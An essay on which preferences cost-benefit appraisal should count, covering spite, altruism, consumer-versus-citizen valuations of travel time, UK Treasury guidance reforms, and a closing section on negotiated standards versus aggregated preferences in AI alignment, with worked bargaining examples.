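Even someone with standing may have preferences that an appraiser refuses to count. Suppose a council wants to install street lights to prevent bicycle thefts. Each bicycle is worth £200 to its owner and £80 to the thief, and the lights cost £150 for every theft they prevent. Preventing a theft is worth £50 more than it costs if the appraiser counts only the owner's loss, but £30 less if the appraiser also counts what the thief would have gained.

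Few people would accept the second calculation, but the compensation test doesn't rule it out, since thieves would also pay for what they want. Ignoring every gain from breaking the law creates a different problem. The minute a driver saves by travelling at 70 miles an hour would count as a benefit if the limit were 70 but not if it were 60, so an appraiser could hardly compare the two limits.

Spite raises a similar problem even when no crime is involved. Suppose a bus stop costs £2,000 and is worth £3,000 to the residents of a hostel, but their neighbours would pay £1,500 to keep it away. If the neighbours expect noise, most appraisers would count the £1,500 as a cost, and the bus stop would fail the appraisal. If the neighbours would pay the same amount simply because they dislike the residents, counting it seems wrong.

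### Concern for other people

Concern for others is more respectable than spite, but it can lead an appraiser to count one benefit twice. Beeson notes in *Citizen preferences and BCA* that people may care about whether others enjoy a public good as well as about their own use of it.

Suppose a crash barrier is worth £100 to Eve and adds £120 to her taxes. Her brother Adam never uses the road, but he values each pound Eve gains at 50p. If asked about the barrier without the tax, he would pay £50 for her to have it. The benefits then seem to total £150, more than the £120 cost, so the barrier passes the cost-benefit test.

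But Adam also cares about Eve's tax bill, which he values at minus £60. The barrier leaves Eve £20 worse off and Adam £10 worse off, so it should fail the appraisal, and the appraiser would have reached that answer by ignoring Adam.

If Adam cares about Eve's safety but not her money, his £50 is a separate benefit. Eve could pay £95 of the cost and Adam £25, and both would be better off. The appraiser therefore needs to know why Adam would pay, and can't tell that from the £50 alone.

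### Acland's boundary

People would also pay to protect rights or to make society fairer, yet appraisers leave out rights and concerns about distribution. Acland (2021), in *What's in, what's out?*, points out that this is inconsistent if appraisal is an application of the compensation test, because appraisal would then have to include everything people would pay for.

Acland proposes a different definition, under which appraisers should include only effects for which *consumer sovereignty* should apply, meaning that each person's own judgement should decide what matters and how much. Measuring an effect by willingness to pay already gives people's judgements that authority, so the measure is appropriate only where those judgements should have it.

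Railton explains that appraisers ask individuals what a quieter street is worth, but ask scientists how dangerous a chemical is, because each person has the most experience of how things affect their own life. This is a good reason to trust a commuter about the value of an hour of her time, but not to let the people willing to pay the most decide who has which rights. Railton adds that policy makers need to ask what justice requires, as well as how much their constituents care about it.

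Rights can instead limit which options an appraiser considers. No appraiser studying a toxin prices the option of lying to the public about its effects or refusing health care to people of certain races. Whittington, Carson and Sterner (2023) describe a long-standing school of appraisers who maximize net benefit within such limits, for instance a cap on the water taken from a river or a tribe's right to fish for salmon.

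Strict limits can block very valuable projects. On an extreme view of property rights that Railton discusses, one homeowner could stop a new railway because its dust and fumes would drift into their garden. The government could avoid this by building the line and then compensating the homeowner, but it would have to actually pay the compensation.

Acland argues that wrongly including an effect does more harm than wrongly excluding one. This seems plausible if officials report the excluded effects separately, since a minister can still consider them but can't easily remove an effect already included in the total. But under the proposal, a positive total no longer shows that the winners could compensate the losers, because it leaves out some of the losers' objections. Someone also has to separate the preferences that count from those that don't. A walker might object to the bypass both because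 she enjoys the water meadow and because she thinks the town has no right to destroy it. A survey that asks what she would pay to save the meadow gets one figure for both reasons.

### Drivers and citizens

People value travel time differently when the government is spending the money, even though travel time looks like a clear case for consumer sovereignty. For *Value of time*, Mouter and Chorus (2016) recruited 719 Dutch people who drove to work at least three days a week, divided them into eight groups and gave each person sixteen choices. Every group saw the same time savings, from 2 to 11 minutes a trip, at equivalent costs, and only the description of the choice differed.

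| Choice | Who saves time | Source of the money | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster route | The respondent | Own income | 5.0 cents |
| Wider road | The respondent | Own income | 3.2 cents |
| Wider road | The respondent | Taxes already collected | 10.3 cents |
| Wider road | 100,000 people, including the respondent | Taxes already collected | 11.1 cents |
| Wider road | 100,000 other people | Taxes already collected | 7.5 cents |
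| Wider road | 100,000 other people | Own income | 1.1 cents |

(The last three rows convert one-off payments into costs per trip, at the researchers' rate of €100 per taxpayer for each €1 per trip.)

People valued saving an hour of travel time at about €3 when choosing a route with their own money and about €6 when choosing a road with tax money. With only about 90 people in each group, the gap could be from about €1.20 to €5.40 an hour. Telling people that 100,000 others would benefit too made almost no difference. But when people would save no time themselves, they still put a substantial value on time savings for others, as long as they didn't have to pay out of their own pockets.

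Mouter and Chorus concluded that people were as careful with tax money as with their own, and that they valued time more when the government provided it. They concluded this because the cost coefficient in their fitted model was almost the same for the group spending tax money as for the group spending its own, while the time coefficient was nearly twice as large. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each coefficient also depends on how consistently the group chose. If the people spending tax money chose twice as consistently as the others, a euro mattered about half as much to them and a minute about the same. In either case, they were willing to spend more euros to save a minute.

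The descriptions also said that taxes would not rise and that other government projects would get less money. Someone who expected the government to waste the money elsewhere had a good reason to support the road.

Preferences about safety show a similar split. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017) found that Dutch drivers were more willing to accept longer trips in return for fewer casualties when they chose as citizens than when they chose as consumers. *The consumer-citizen duality*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives ten reasons for this difference. Part of it may be that the change in risk on any one trip is so small. If 100,000 commuters each make 500 trips a year, preventing one death a year cuts the risk of each trip by 1 in 50 million. A driver may ignore that when choosing a route, but would probably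 take it into account as a citizen after reading that one fewer person would die each year.

Supporters of using citizens' answers argue that these answers fit the decision better, because governments spend taxes on projects that affect many people. Critics reply that supporters have no convincing alternative grounded in economic theory. Mouter and Chorus take no side. Koopmans and Mouter cite evidence that the split extends to discounting, because people discount future payments to society less than those to themselves.

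Citizens' answers are hard to add up because they can combine a person's own gain, concern for others and a view of what governments are for. An appraiser who added citizens' support for a road to the travellers' own savings would count some of the same minutes twice. Consumers' answers avoid most of this problem, but they can't show whether the government should pay for faster travel at all. Acland's principle suggests including consumers' value of time in the total and telling ministers separately what citizens want. The case for replacing consumers' values with citizens' would be stronger if people kept to their answers as citizens after seeing what travellers would choose for themselves.

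### Beside the total

Railton wants appraisers to supply information rather than decisions, and to resist the temptation of a "grand sum". They should report which groups gain and lose, and how uncertain each figure is. For the bypass, the summary would list the quieter and noisier homes as well as the damage to the meadow. A minister who rejects the road to save the meadow is still treating the meadow as worth at least the £37 million net benefit, but voters know that the minister made that judgement. Appraisers also have to make clear in the summary that the £37 million already includes the noise, or the minister may count the noise twice.

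British officials have been moving in this direction. For years, regional leaders complained that the Treasury's guidance held back investment outside London and the south-east. In 2025, five years after an earlier review, a second review found a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the February 2026 guidance states that no single measure is enough to judge value for money. It also adds summary tables that set out costs, benefits and risks together, and calls for rigorous scrutiny of projects with low ratios. The government is also testing joint appraisals of housing, transport and other projects in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth, because a station may be worth more if new homes are built around it.

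The complaint about over-emphasis seems to conflict with the studies that found little relation between appraisal results and what politicians choose to build. Even in Sweden, where the transport administration follows the results closely, politicians' own decisions followed them only weakly, and only for small projects. In Norway, politicians used ratios to pick out projects that needed a closer look. Dutch members of parliament sometimes received an appraisal only days before the deciding debate.

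Both findings could be true. Koopmans and Mouter report that civil servants use poor results to stop weak projects before they reach national ministers. Suppose officials drop every project with a benefit-cost ratio below 1.5, and ministers then choose among the rest for other reasons. A statistician who studied only the ministers' choices would find no effect of the ratio, even though officials had already used it to eliminate many projects. A fuller summary for ministers would come too late to help those projects, so officials need to look beyond the ratio at the early stages too.

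### Standards instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI developers should not aim to satisfy people's combined preferences at all. They want each system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should refuse to help its user harm others.

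Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons. Annotators are usually asked which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which would make their own lives better. Their choices are evidence about a standard for good answers, so developers who train on them are already teaching models a rough version of that standard. Preferences can also be the wrong thing to count. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their enjoyment favours building it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving the copyright holders a veto. They also doubt that people will ever agree on one scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses, and they fear that a single system built to maximise humanity's preferences would concentrate power and serve its creators.

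The strongest reply is that people disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues observe that a written constitution for an AI system is itself the result of combining people's preferences, "one level up". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards much more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences. They suggest handling any remaining disagreement by using the standards people would hypothetically accept, or by letting each group run its own system if this does little harm to others.

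People can reach an agreement without adding up their preferences. Suppose readers and authors negotiate how much a chatbot may quote from books, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Under one rule from bargaining theory, proposed by John Nash, they choose the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what that side would get without a deal.

| Standard | Readers' gain | Authors' gain | Sum | Product |
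|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote freely | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Quote short passages | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Never quote | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Adding the gains and multiplying them both select short passages. If the authors' gains were all ten times larger, the sum would be highest for never quoting (62 against 45), but the product would still be highest for short passages, because every product would be ten times larger. Multiplying therefore works without anyone comparing how much readers and authors care.

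But multiplying the parties' gains rewards bargaining power. Suppose the authors could get 3 by suing instead of agreeing. Allowing short passages would then gain them only 1 more than suing, and a ban on quoting would gain them 3 more. The products would be 5 for short passages and 6 for the ban, so the ban would be chosen. A job applicant has no such threat to make when an AI system summarises their application badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want negotiations to start from a fair position, or to produce standards that nobody could reasonably reject, but people also disagree about what is fair and reasonable.

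To make their case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have to show that people still agree once a standard is specific enough to settle real cases. Nearly everyone might accept that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but that doesn't settle whether it should be blunt about a bad novel. Researchers could ask the same people to vote on standards and on the answers that follow from them, and see which they disagree about less. The voters would need to include people like the job applicant, who are affected by the system without using it.

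Halpern and colleagues' reply shows that negotiators need some rule for settling disagreements, but not that the rule should be a sum of everyone's preferences. Anyone who wants a sum would have to justify its common scale to the people who lose by it, and say whether the sum includes spite or the pleasure of reading stories copied without permission.
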